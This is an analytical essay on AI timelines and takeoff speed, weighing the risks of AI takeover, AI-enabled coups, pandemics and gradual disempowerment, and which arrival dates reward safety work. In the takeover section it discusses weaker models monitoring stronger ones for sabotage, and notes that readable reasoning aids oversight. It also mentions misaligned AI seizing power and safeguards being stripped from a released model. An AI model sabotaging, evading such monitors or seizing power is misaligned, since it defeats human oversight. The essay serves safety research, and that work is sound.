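How fast the software loop could run depends on whether AI's skill at choosing experiments improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. If it does, each doubling of AI's capabilities takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the last. The total is 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months, which never exceeds 12, so AI would reach whatever limits exist within a year. If each doubling instead takes a fifth longer than the last (6 months, then 7.2, then 8.6), progress slows until the company can get more computing power.

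In some simulations with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), AI goes from superhuman researcher to superintelligence within months, while in others the intelligence explosion fizzles out. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30% chance that going from automated coder to superintelligence would take less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. The model on its own gave 26% and 43%. Lifland's three-year figure is much higher partly because the model leaves out automated chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These take longer to get going than software research, but they could sustain a takeoff that software alone could not.

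AI research could be automated by a medium date without a runaway loop. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It leaves out the mechanisms behind the fastest takeoffs but still has AI automating more than 99% of AI research around 2032. METR also found that the larger model's date for the automated coder could move from 2028 to 2049 depending on whether the length of task that AI can complete is assumed to grow faster than exponentially. This one disputed assumption can therefore shift a forecast from the earliest of the three scenarios to beyond the latest.

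AI that arrives late can also improve quickly if something other than difficulty caused the delay. Suppose governments banned the most advanced AI for fifteen years while chip factories kept running. Anyone who then broke the ban would have far more computing power than developers have now, and might improve AI very quickly. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord accepts that a moratorium could backfire this way, with computing power accumulating and many developers waiting just below the threshold. Anyone planning for a late arrival therefore needs to consider what would cause the delay.

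### Risk from waiting and risk from the transition

Some risks accumulate for as long as the world waits for advanced AI, and others come from its arrival. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses Nick Bostrom's terms for these. A *state risk* comes from being in a vulnerable condition, such as living on a planet that asteroids can hit, and it grows every year that the condition lasts. A *step risk*, or transition risk, comes from a single event, such as building the first superintelligence, and stops growing once the event is over. A superintelligence that did what people wanted could remove many state risks, for instance by deflecting asteroids.

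The 2022 paper makes a rough guess that a superintelligence built that year would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. For the risks of waiting, it uses estimates from Ord's *The Precipice*: about a 1 in 10,000 chance of existential catastrophe per century from all natural risks together (0.0001 percentage points a year), and about a 1 in 1,000 chance from nuclear war (0.001 points a year). On these numbers, waiting a year removes a thousand times as much risk from AI as it adds from nuclear war. There is little evidence for the one-point guess, but even if it were a hundred times too high, the reduction in AI risk would still exceed the added risk from nuclear war.

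Dangerous new technologies make waiting riskier. The 2022 paper treats synthetic biology as a separate step risk, which humanity might get through more safely with a superintelligence to help. Taylor and MacAskill suggest that early AI may itself raise the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic, until much better AI provides protection. Waiting adds the most risk during the period when AI can help someone design a plague but can't yet help everyone else stop it, and much less before then. A slow takeoff makes this period longer because AI spends more time at intermediate levels. That gives people more time to prevent an AI takeover, but it also gives terrorists more time to use intermediate AI.

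Taylor and MacAskill each guessed the chance, over roughly the next century, of a catastrophe not caused by AI takeover or a seizure of power. Taylor put it at 3%, 4% and 5% for arrival in 2027, 2035 and 2045, and MacAskill at 1.5%, 3% and 4.5%. Moving arrival from 2027 to 2045 adds two or three percentage points over 18 years, or 0.1 to 0.2 points a year. That is more than a hundred times the figure for nuclear war, but well below the one point a year that alignment research might remove. The comparison is loose because Taylor and MacAskill also count disasters that humanity would survive.

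### AI takeover

The case for lower takeover risk on longer timelines rests mainly on takeoff speed. According to Taylor and MacAskill, the most workable ways of preventing a takeover use weaker models, which developers have reason to trust, to restrain stronger ones. The weaker model can grade the stronger one's work during training, watch it for signs of sabotage, and look for security holes before the stronger model finds them. This works only while the gap in capability is small. Developers can check each new model with the one before it if AI improves gradually, but if it improves enormously within a few months, the last model they trust may be too weak to understand what the newest one is doing.

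More years would also bring more researchers, more money, and more knowledge of mathematics, computer security and AI itself. Governments and charities would have longer to notice the problem. But these benefits are not guaranteed. Research done in the 2020s will help in 2045 only if it still applies to the AI of that time, and the 2022 paper points out that experiments on the wrong kind of system may be of little use. Ord adds in his essay for Forethought that people who warn about AI may lose influence if many years pass without the upheaval they described.

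A serious argument for earlier arrival is that superintelligence would then be more likely to come from today's methods, which may be unusually safe. Companies first train their models on huge amounts of human writing. This gives the models a deep understanding of what people value, which makes it fairly easy to then train them to act on those values. Taylor and MacAskill contrast this with an AI that had learned from scratch by winning strategy games such as *StarCraft*, and which might not understand human goals at all. Current models also reason in text that people can read. Ord told Wiblin that this was an extraordinary and unexpected help to safety, and that research to replace it with unreadable reasoning could be among the most harmful ever done.

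Taylor and MacAskill still conclude that takeover risk is probably lower on longer timelines, and that seems right. The safety advantages of current AI could disappear well before 2035. Companies already add a lot of reinforcement learning after training on human text, and they could give up readable reasoning as soon as something else worked better. In a fast takeoff, they could make many such changes within a year, with little time to check the results. These advantages would be a much stronger argument for early arrival if the first superintelligence were sure to resemble the models of 2026, but automated research could change how AI is trained before then.

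### Coups and extreme concentration of power

People could also use AI to take power for themselves. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson and co-authors, is about how a small group might do so. In the past, anyone who seized a country needed many others to cooperate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that those people can refuse orders. A ruler whose police, soldiers and officials were AIs would no longer face that check.

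Taylor's estimates of the risk of a coup fall and then rise again as the date of arrival moves later. A fast takeoff makes a coup easier because one company or government may gain an enormous lead before courts, legislatures or rivals can react. In a slower takeoff, more groups would have AI of similar strength, and institutions would have time to prepare. This suggests a lower risk at later dates, but Taylor also thinks that China is more likely to win a later race, which raises her estimates again.

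Taylor's estimate concerns a very extreme outcome, in which fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources at some point in roughly the next century. She assumes that no AI takeover has happened. For each date she guesses how likely the US and China are to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and how likely extreme concentration would be in each case. Multiplying each country's chance of an advantage by the chance of concentration that follows, and adding the two products, gives the total risk:

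risk = P(US advantage) × P(concentration if US) + P(China advantage) × P(concentration if China)

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the US gains a decisive advantage | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| Chance of extreme concentration if it does | 22% | 10% | 7% |
| Risk by way of the US | 18.7% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Chance that China gains a decisive advantage | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Chance of extreme concentration if it does | 50% | 50% | 50% |
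| Risk by way of China | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Total risk | 23.7% | 20.5% | 27.5% |
| Chance of avoiding it, from these products | 76.3% | 79.5% | 72.6% |
| Chance of avoiding it, as published | 76% | 80% | 75% |

The risk is lowest for 2035. By then the danger of an American coup has fallen by more than two thirds, while China's chance of winning is still well below its 2045 level. The products match the published figures for 2027 and 2035 after rounding, but the 2045 product is more than two points below the published figure. Taylor does not explain the difference, but it does not affect the order of the three dates.

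The calculation also assigns no risk to the cases in which neither country gains a decisive advantage, which make up 5% of all cases in 2027 and 15% in both 2035 and 2045. This understates the risk. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a December 2025 interview that power could also concentrate gradually, without a coup. Adding some risk for these cases would raise the totals for 2035 and 2045 more than the total for 2027, and would widen the mismatch with the published 2045 figure.

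Arrival in 2045 comes out riskier than arrival in 2035 only because of the rows about China. If a Chinese lead carried the same chances of extreme concentration as an American one (22%, 10% and 7%), the total risk would fall from 20.9% for 2027 to 8.5% for 2035 and 6% for 2045. With Taylor's other guesses unchanged, 2035 is the safest date as long as the chance under a Chinese lead is between about 15% and 66%. Below that range the safest date is 2045, and above it 2027. Her conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the figure being exactly 50%, but it does depend on China being considerably more dangerous than the US in her later scenarios.

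That premise is open to dispute, since Taylor offers no argument for a one-in-two chance that fewer than 20 people would control the whole world's resources. China already concentrates political power much more than the US does, and it has fewer independent institutions that could resist a seizure of power, but rule by a large party is still very far from control by so few people. The 7% for the US in 2045 also assumes that American institutions will hold up for another two decades. Ord doubts, in his Forethought essay, that anyone can know what state the US will be in even by 2035. China's chance of leading is uncertain too. It depends largely on whether China can make advanced chips at home, and Ord thinks American export controls may have encouraged it to learn how.

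MacAskill's own guesses follow the same pattern. He puts the chance of avoiding extreme concentration at 80.1% for arrival in 2027, 86.5% for 2035 and 80.1% for 2045. This is only weak confirmation, since he uses the same 50% for China.

A human coup would also raise the risk of AI takeover. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI-enabled coups* observes that plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them, and could not easily use other people to keep those systems under control. Misaligned AI could then take power for itself. The two risks are therefore not independent and can't simply be added together. This matters most in the 2027 scenario, where both are high.

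### War, engineered pandemics and cyberattack

The risk of a war between great powers depends on both the speed of takeoff and the date of arrival. Taylor suggests that in a very fast takeoff, one side might gain a decisive advantage before the other had considered fighting. In a very slow one, governments would have time to negotiate treaties. The risk may be highest at a pace in between, where a country can see that it is losing the race and still has time to attack. A later arrival also leaves more years in which war could break out before the intelligence explosion, over Taiwan or for reasons unrelated to AI.

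Such a war would not require AI to be as powerful as governments believed. Jedlička describes a related danger within societies in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). His "social singularity" is a sudden break in the life of a society that people bring about because they expect advanced AI, possibly before the AI exists. He compares such expectations to a bank run, in which customers who fear that a bank will fail cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, a government convinced that its rival was about to gain permanent dominance would have a reason to strike first, even if the rival's AI project was failing. That fear is more urgent when timelines are short, although it has more time to arise when they are long.

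Taylor considers two opposing effects of a later arrival on the risk of engineered pandemics. By 2035 or 2045, governments are more likely to have laws and technical safeguards in place before the most dangerous capabilities arrive. But far more people would also have had access to AI that could help them build a weapon, and for longer. Her figures for catastrophes in general rise only slightly with time, which suggests she expects the two effects to nearly cancel out. This is a guess, since nobody knows how to forecast the contest between attackers and defenders, and she says the numbers are hard to justify.

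The risk from cyberattacks similarly depends on whether defences spread as widely as the means of attack. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) gives two endings for a scenario in which AI progress slows and the technology spreads widely. In one, cybercrime rises, but large companies and essential services adopt strong AI defences and life goes on much as before. In the other, a company releases a powerful model with safeguards against misuse, and outsiders remove them within weeks. Hackers then overwhelm small businesses and city governments, and nobody can recall the model because copies are all over the internet. Progress has not slowed as the scenario assumed, but the contrast between the endings still applies to a long wait. Large organisations can usually afford to keep up with attackers, so a decade of wide access to AI does the most harm to people and organisations that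 can't.

### Public reasoning and the choice of values

AI can start to damage public reasoning long before superintelligence arrives. Ord complained to Wiblin that current models give users convincing answers, like those in a persuasive essay, instead of setting out the facts and pointing to the weaknesses in their own argument. He also suspects their answers are becoming vaguer and harder to disprove, but not necessarily more accurate. A society that relied on such models for twenty years could reach the transition with worse judgement than it has today.

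It could also reach the transition with better judgement. Taylor and MacAskill expect AI tools for reasoning and coordination to spread along with AI propaganda, and they weakly expect wider use to be good overall. They are less hopeful about what happens afterwards, when superhuman AI could tailor its persuasion to each person or invent false ideologies that many people found compelling. Taylor worries more about this in the 2045 scenario than in the earlier ones, even though a slower takeoff would give institutions more warning, but she says she has particularly little confidence in her numbers here. MacAskill raises the possibility that only a state with tight control over information could protect its people from such persuasion, which would count in favour of a Chinese lead. He thinks it more likely that good ideas would win in an open society. Nobody has observed persuasion of this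 kind, so there is little reason to be confident that a later or an earlier date would be safer.

The date matters more clearly for hasty lock-in of values. People might hand control to AI systems before thinking carefully about what those systems should aim for, and later generations might be unable to change the decision. In a fast takeoff in 2027, a few companies and officials would make these choices within months, under pressure from rivals. Taylor thinks lock-in of values that are not quite right is especially likely on short timelines. More time would allow more work in philosophy and political theory, and more public debate about who should decide.

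More time reduces the danger of hurried decisions, but it does much less to reduce the danger that the wrong people will decide. Even if no group of fewer than 20 people takes control, a somewhat larger group could, and Taylor gives 100 people as an example. MacAskill notes that the smaller the group, the less likely it is to include anyone with good values. He thinks such concentration is much more likely if China wins, so the disputed premise matters here too. On any timeline, individuals and states could also use new technology to prevent themselves or their descendants from ever taking other values seriously.

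### Gradual loss of human influence

Humanity could lose control of its future without any coup, takeover or sudden jump in AI's abilities. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well today largely because they need people. In the US, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, firms that keep people in charge will lose out to firms that don't. Wages will shrink, and consumers will have less say over what the economy produces. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies will have less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already the case in some oil-rich states.

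The obvious remedies can make people more dependent. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people keep their purchasing power but depend on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the loss to begin early. People who think AI will soon do a job have less reason to train for it, and employers have less reason to train them, so human skills may decline before AI has replaced anyone.

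This risk probably grows over time. In the 2045 scenario, AI could spend many years replacing workers and officials before it could do all of AI research. By the time the intelligence explosion began, the public might have less power to influence it than they would today. In the 2027 scenario, human institutions would still be much as they are today at the transition, but they would have almost no time to act.

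Davidson doubts that the process would disempower everyone. In his reply, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, he points out that people will still own capital after AI has taken their jobs, and that AI can invest it for them. Governments could also tax any wages that AI systems earned. If someone had solved alignment, the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them of what was coming. He thinks such a small group could probably coordinate to avoid losing power. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite technical alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

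This reply is strong for the few dozen but much weaker for everyone else. Davidson accepts that competition could leave most people without influence while a small number of owners and officials kept theirs. That would be a slower route to extreme concentration of power, much like the one Hadshar describes, and Taylor's calculation does not include it.

Davidson also argues that work on this problem can wait. A takeover or a coup may be irreversible by the time anyone notices it, whereas people can study a gradual loss of influence as it happens and respond with the help of much better AI. Jedlička criticises gradual scenarios for describing societies that slide into disaster without meaningful opposition. Past technologies have provoked movements, conflicts and reversals, and he sees no reason to expect less from AI. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they think that people's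 ability to resist will shrink along with their economic and political importance. A general strike, for example, achieves little if AI does all the work. The longest timelines give both opposition and this loss of leverage the most time to develop. Nobody knows which would develop faster, so the risk's gradual pace is not by itself a good reason to postpone work on it.

An early arrival would not remove the risk either. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the process is gradual only by comparison with the usual takeover story. Ord told Wiblin that even a superintelligence might need six months to 20 years, depending on the job, to gain the experience that senior jobs require. If AI research became fully automated in 2027, people could therefore still be losing their place in the economy throughout the 2030s. They would have superintelligent help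 by then, and Davidson expects millions of AI systems, thinking more than a hundred times faster than humans, to spend those years improving alignment. That help would be very useful if the AI was already aligned well enough to provide it.

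## In which timelines does effort do the most good?

Advanced AI would probably be more dangerous if it arrived early rather than late, but preparing for an early arrival may not do the most good. A scenario can be so dangerous that nothing people do now would prevent disaster, or so safe that it needs no help. Many people who work on AI safety believe that their work does the most good if AI arrives soon, and that they should act as if it will even if they think it probably won't. This argument is fairly strong for people who already have the skills and contacts to reduce the risk of AI takeover. It is weaker for funders, and weaker still for people trying to improve the world after a successful transition to advanced AI.

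### Why effort might count for more if time is short

In *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* (kokotajlod, 2020), Daniel Kokotajlo asked other forum users what should push people towards plans for short or long timelines, apart from how likely each was. His own timelines were shortening at the time. The answers contain early versions of most of the arguments still in use. *What timelines to act on* (Oscar Delaney, 2026) gives a more recent list.

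The most common argument for focusing on short timelines is that safety work is more neglected in them. If AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, the people already working on safety will be most of those who ever get the chance, so each of them contributes a larger share of the total work. Extra work also tends to help less as more people join, because the first people to join take the most promising tasks. If every doubling of the total helps equally, one more researcher in a field of 2,000 adds half as much as one more in a field of 1,000. Safety work may not become steadily less neglected as timelines lengthen, though. One answer to Kokotajlo suggests that if AI progress stalled for many years, people might dismiss safety researchers as doomsayers and leave the field, so the problem could be neglected again by the time AI research is automated.

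Short timelines are also easier to plan for. We can guess which companies would build transformative AI in 2027, roughly how they would train it, and who would govern the countries they work in. Someone preparing for 2045 can guess very little of this. They could spend years developing ways to monitor language models and then find that the first superintelligence uses a different design.

This second argument, predictability, applies mainly to specialised work. In *Timelines to what?*, a post for the newsletter of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, tlevin (2026) points out that researchers preparing for long timelines have to speculate about unfamiliar AI, whereas a master's degree in public policy is useful in many situations. So predictability is a good reason against picking a technical research agenda for 2045 now, but a much weaker reason against training people who might be useful then.

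What Delaney calls *firefighting* depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is. If the overall chance of catastrophe is low, most of it probably comes from unusually early arrival, when nobody is ready. Suppose that transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving before 2030, a 40% chance of arriving in the 2030s and a 40% chance of arriving later, and that the risk of takeover in those three cases is 27%, 5% and 1%. Early arrival then contributes 0.20 × 27 = 5.4 percentage points of risk, the 2030s contribute 2 points, and later arrival contributes 0.4. About 70% of the total risk therefore comes from early arrival, which has only a 20% chance of happening. Whether that justifies concentrating on the early period also depends on how much of the risk anyone can remove.

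### What a longer wait would add

People who expect to have more influence later usually cite growth first. Mia Taylor and William MacAskill's note for Forethought bases its growth rates on effective altruism, a movement of people trying to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, which has supplied much of AI safety's funding and staff. A footnote in the newsletter edition, *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, cites Benjamin Todd's estimate that membership grew by 10% to 20% a year between 2015 and 2020. The money that donors had committed rose by about 24% a year from 2015 to 2021, excluding $16.5 billion from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed. Taylor and MacAskill think growth of 10% to 25% a year could plausibly continue, which would make the movement two to six times as large after eight years and about 6 to 55 times as large after eighteen.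 They accept that it could also fade, lose its money or drift away from its values.

Whether this growth increases leverage depends on who is making the decision. The movement as a whole can do more with more people and money, but for one member, growth in everyone else's efforts is the crowding that the neglectedness argument describes. A student who will be running a research team in ten years may gain influence faster than the field grows, and so matter more later, but a senior official already at the height of their career probably won't. Delaney notes that many people in AI safety are still quite junior, which gives them a reason to hope for and plan around longer timelines.

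Understanding should improve too. Researchers have studied some of the main dangers, including AI-enabled coups and gradual disempowerment, in depth for only a few years, so another decade might reveal much better ways to prevent them. However, one respondent to Kokotajlo's question saw something "fishy" in this, because people learn most about transformative AI as it comes close. If it is coming soon, today's researchers already know a good deal about what it will be like. If it is twenty years away, they may need most of that time to reach the same point. The respondent thought that having more time and starting with less knowledge roughly cancelled out. That seems right for knowledge of particular AI systems, but less so for philosophy, economics or the design of institutions, which can advance whether or not AI does.

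Politics could also become easier. Delaney suggests that anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to accept AI safety regulation might do better to plan for a later government. This is a reason to favor timelines in which AI arrives after the presidential term ends in January 2029, but not to favor 2045 over 2035. Some other work, such as negotiating a treaty, may succeed only if there is time for many successive steps.

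### Why pessimists and optimists reach opposite conclusions

Firefighting has a counterpart for people who think catastrophe is very likely. Delaney calls it "playing to your outs", a phrase from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is losing badly works out which cards could still win the game (the "outs") and plays as if one of them will turn up. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a 2022 forum post, applied the idea to AI. It was a response to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, who had written that "doubling our chances of survival will only take them from 0% to 0%". If early AI means near-certain doom, then AI arrives late in most of the worlds where humanity survives, and those seem to be the worlds to prepare for.

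The disagreement between firefighters and people playing to their outs is easier to see on a *logistic curve*, a standard S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to how favourable conditions are:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here *p* is the chance of avoiding takeover, and *x* combines everything that affects it, such as the difficulty of alignment and the effort people have put in. The curve is steepest at *x* = 0, where *p* is 50%, and nearly flat at both ends. Its slope is *p*(1 − *p*). A little extra effort therefore helps most when success and failure are about equally likely, just as one vote matters most in a close election.

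Suppose three people agree that waiting until 2035 would improve *x* by 2, and waiting until 2045 would improve it by another 2. They disagree only about the starting point, which the optimist puts at 1, the moderate at −2 and the pessimist at −5. The table shows each person's chance of success, followed by how many percentage points a small push (0.1 on the *x* scale) would add.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
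|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 73%, +1.9 | 95%, +0.4 | 99%, +0.06 |
| Moderate | 12%, +1.1 | 50%, +2.5 | 88%, +1.0 |
| Pessimist | 0.7%, +0.07 | 5%, +0.5 | 27%, +2.0 |

The optimist can do about thirty times as much good in a 2027 timeline as in a 2045 timeline, and the reverse is true for the pessimist. The moderate can do the most good in a 2035 timeline. None of them has made a mistake, and they could all agree about when AI will arrive.

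The slope also shows when each of Delaney's arguments is sound. Firefighting weights a date by the chance of failure there, 1 − *p*, while playing to your outs weights it by the chance of success, *p*. The slope multiplies the two. When success is very likely, *p* is close to 1 and hardly changes the product, so firefighting is nearly right. When failure is very likely, 1 − *p* is close to 1, so playing to your outs is nearly right. Both arguments go wrong in the middle, where neither factor is close to 1.

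*When you plan according to your AI timelines* (Ladish, 2023) gave extra weight to futures in which humanity survives, and drew replies that make this point. Jeffrey Ladish saw a 70% chance of AGI within twenty years, but planned around a date about thirty years away, a rough guess at the typical surviving future. One commenter asked why anyone should assume success, since the futures heading for failure are the ones that need help, and proposed multiplying the probability of each date by *p* − *p*², the slope of the logistic curve. Another pointed out that nobody can pick out a single future "on a knife's edge" and plan for it, because which futures are close depends on the plan and on what everybody else does.

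Yudkowsky proposed measuring progress by the *log-odds* of survival, the *x* in the formula, and this measure would not favour late dates. On that scale, raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% counts about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%, because both roughly double the odds. Measuring progress this way can help people stay motivated when the odds are terrible. But the second change reduces the risk by about seventeen times as much, so someone choosing between dates should compare the changes in probability.

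The table also leaves out neglectedness, because it assumes that each person's push is the same size at every date. Suppose instead that one person's push shrinks in proportion as the field grows. If the field grows by 10% a year, the pessimist still does the most good in 2045, but above about 16% the pessimist's best date becomes 2035. The moderate's best date moves from 2035 to 2027 above about 11%. Both thresholds are within the 10% to 25% range that Taylor and MacAskill find plausible. Crowding therefore favors earlier dates for everyone, and pessimism alone is not enough to justify planning for the 2040s.

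Playing to your outs is also hard in practice. Card players know which cards are in the deck, but commenters on the 2022 post warned that nobody knows all the ways AI could go well, and that people who fix on one supposed out may ruin others they had not noticed. A hundred people each pursuing a favourite long shot could also get in one another's way. The post warns against assuming that some clever scheme will work, and recommends spending much of the time looking for outs.

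Even people planning for a late success may still need to act early. Ladish thought that in more than 80% of the worlds where people build aligned AGI, they first gain over five extra years, either by agreeing to hold off or by using a limited AI to help them do so. If that is right, many of the worlds where the pessimist sees hope have long timelines because somebody acted early to delay AGI. Work on delaying AI must take effect before AI would otherwise arrive, so the people doing it have to care about short timelines even if all their hope lies in long ones.

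### The value of a future without takeover

So far, success has meant only that AI does not take over. Delaney's list also includes the possibility that the best futures are easier to reach if there is more time to prepare, which matters to anyone who thinks that avoiding takeover is not enough. Forethought's note builds this into a calculation. Taylor and MacAskill divide the good that people can do into two kinds:

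takeover impact = reduction in the risk of takeover × value of a future without takeover

trajectory impact = increase in the value of a future without takeover × chance of avoiding takeover

People who make AI systems easier to monitor are mostly aiming for takeover impact, while people who make coups harder or help the public reason better are mostly aiming for trajectory impact. Each group depends on others to solve the other problem, since preventing an AI takeover achieves much less if a dictator then takes control of the world, and better institutions achieve nothing if AI removes them.

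Forethought's footnote gives the formal version. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding takeover and *K* the value of the future if people do avoid it. The scale for *K* runs from 0, the value of a future after takeover, to 1, the value of the best achievable future. The expected value of the future is then *P* × *K*. If some action changes *P* from *P*₀ to *P*₁ and *K* from *K*₀ to *K*₁, the gain is

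*P*₁*K*₁ − *P*₀*K*₀ = (*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀)

The first term on the right is takeover impact and the second is trajectory impact. For example, if *P* rises from 0.80 to 0.81 and *K* from 0.27 to 0.28, the takeover impact is 0.01 × 0.27 = 0.0027 and the trajectory impact is 0.81 × 0.01 = 0.0081. A one-point gain in value is worth three times as much here as a one-point cut in takeover risk, because avoiding takeover is already likely but a good future is not. However, a point of *K* may be much harder to gain than a point of *P*, so this does not show that trajectory work is better.

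To compare work on preventing AI takeover across dates, Taylor and MacAskill needed to estimate *K* for each date. They assumed that nearly all the expected value comes from the chance of a near-best future, and that several kinds of failure in the next century would make such a future very unlikely. They guessed the chance of avoiding each failure, given that people had avoided AI takeover and the failures above it in the table, and multiplied these chances together.

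| Chance of | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values among those with power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or aggregation | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
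| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Value of the future, from these factors | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

"Good enough" values are those that would lead to the best values after enough careful thought. A failure of reflection means this thought never happens, for instance because people lock in their values too early or fall for a corrupting ideology. A failure of aggregation means groups with different values cannot strike bargains that would give each most of what it wants, perhaps because some make threats. The full list has a fifth factor, the chance of a near-best future once people have avoided all these failures. Taylor and MacAskill had no strong view on how it varies with the date, so they set it to 1 throughout.

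The published figures do not quite match the products of their factors. Taylor's factors for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not the published 0.14. This correction makes 2035 about 1.75 times as valuable as 2045, rather than the 1.93 times given in the note. MacAskill's 2045 factors multiply to 0.042, which raises his ratio of 2035 to 2045 from 1.58 to 1.62. Both authors still rank 2035 first. Taylor still ranks 2045 last, while MacAskill has 2027 and 2045 almost level.

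### How much more early work must achieve

These figures set a threshold for anyone choosing between preparing for 2027 and preparing for 2035. Suppose a person could cut takeover risk by *r*₂₇ percentage points if AI arrived in 2027, or by *r*₃₅ points if it arrived in 2035. Preparing for 2027 has more takeover impact if

*r*₂₇ × *K*₂₇ > *r*₃₅ × *K*₃₅, or equivalently *r*₂₇ / *r*₃₅ > *K*₃₅ / *K*₂₇

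The ratio on the right is 0.27 / 0.21 = 1.29 for Taylor and 0.068 / 0.044 = 1.54 for MacAskill. Someone who could remove one point of risk in 2035 must therefore be able to remove about 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027 before the earlier date offers more leverage. For 2045 to offer more leverage than 2035, the reduction in 2045 would have to be 62% to 75% larger, based on the corrected products.

Dividing the factors for one date by those for another shows where the thresholds come from.

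| Factor | 2035 ÷ 2027, Taylor | 2035 ÷ 2027, MacAskill | 2035 ÷ 2045, Taylor | 2035 ÷ 2045, MacAskill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| Other catastrophes | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Good enough values | 1.14 | 1.22 | 1.18 | 1.42 |
| Reflection and aggregation | 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.38 | 1.04 |
| Product | 1.31 | 1.56 | 1.75 | 1.62 |

Taylor and MacAskill name extreme concentration of power as the main thing that lowers the value of an early arrival. Yet they estimate that this factor makes the future only 5% to 8% more valuable after arrival in 2035 than after arrival in 2027. Most of the gap in value between the two dates comes from values and reflection. Part of that still concerns concentration, because both authors count power falling to a hundred people, rather than to fewer than twenty, under values. But Taylor calls the numbers for values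 and reflection "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure about reflection. If values and reflection were rated the same at both dates, work on an early arrival would need to achieve only about 4% to 6% more than work on a 2035 arrival.

Taylor and MacAskill also prefer 2035 to 2045 for different reasons. Taylor attributes most of the gap to reflection, because she worries about ideological conflict and corrupted values on long timelines. MacAskill sees almost no difference in reflection and attributes most of the gap to who holds power. Their similar totals are therefore weaker confirmation than they look, especially since both give China a larger role at later dates and assume that this is bad.

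Modest changes to the guesses would reverse the order. If Taylor's 2027 guesses rose from 57% to 65% for values and from 50% to 58% for reflection, 2027 would come out slightly ahead of 2035. Taylor and MacAskill say they could easily have ranked short timelines highest if they had used a slightly different model or made the estimates on a different day. They had expected longer timelines to do best, because early ones seemed so chaotic, but changed their minds when they took account of China's growing chance of leading. They see the main lesson as conceptual, that people should ask what kind of future they would be saving as well as how likely they are to save it. That lesson does not depend on the exact guesses. The figure of 30% to 50% is useful mainly because it is small. A person who thinks they could do three times as much about takeover in 2027 as in 2035 need not worry much about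 whether Taylor or MacAskill is right.

### Who should plan for which date

Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that early work by people who already understand the problem and can start at once clears the threshold. Skilled people will probably be scarcer than money on short timelines, because there will be no time to train more. Many safety researchers now work at or with the leading AI companies, so a new safeguard has a fair chance of being adopted. That access may not last. They would probably have less influence over a government project, and even less over one in China.

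Other estimates favour short timelines more strongly. In the Coefficient Giving post, tlevin assumes that work does three times as much good in worlds where the important decisions come before 2029 as in worlds where they come between 2029 and 2036, and only a third as much after that. If the threefold advantage applies to reducing takeover risk, it is well above Forethought's threshold, and early work is still about twice as valuable after allowing for the better future in 2035. With this weighting, tlevin's worked example, a two-year master's degree starting in 2027, changes from a good investment to a bad one. But tlevin says the multipliers are quite possibly "totally wrong". They come from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey.

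Delaney, who commented on a draft of Forethought's note *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, still thinks the reasons to focus on shorter timelines are a bit stronger. He suggests planning around the 30th percentile, the date by which one sees a 30% chance of arrival. That date depends heavily on whose forecast one uses. It is about 2029 in Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution and the mid-2040s in the median answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. One reader of the note's forum copy disagreed with Delaney and thought people were neglecting medium and long timelines, perhaps because of social pressures. Delaney would like someone to measure how much effort goes to each, which would help settle whether short timelines are still the neglected ones.

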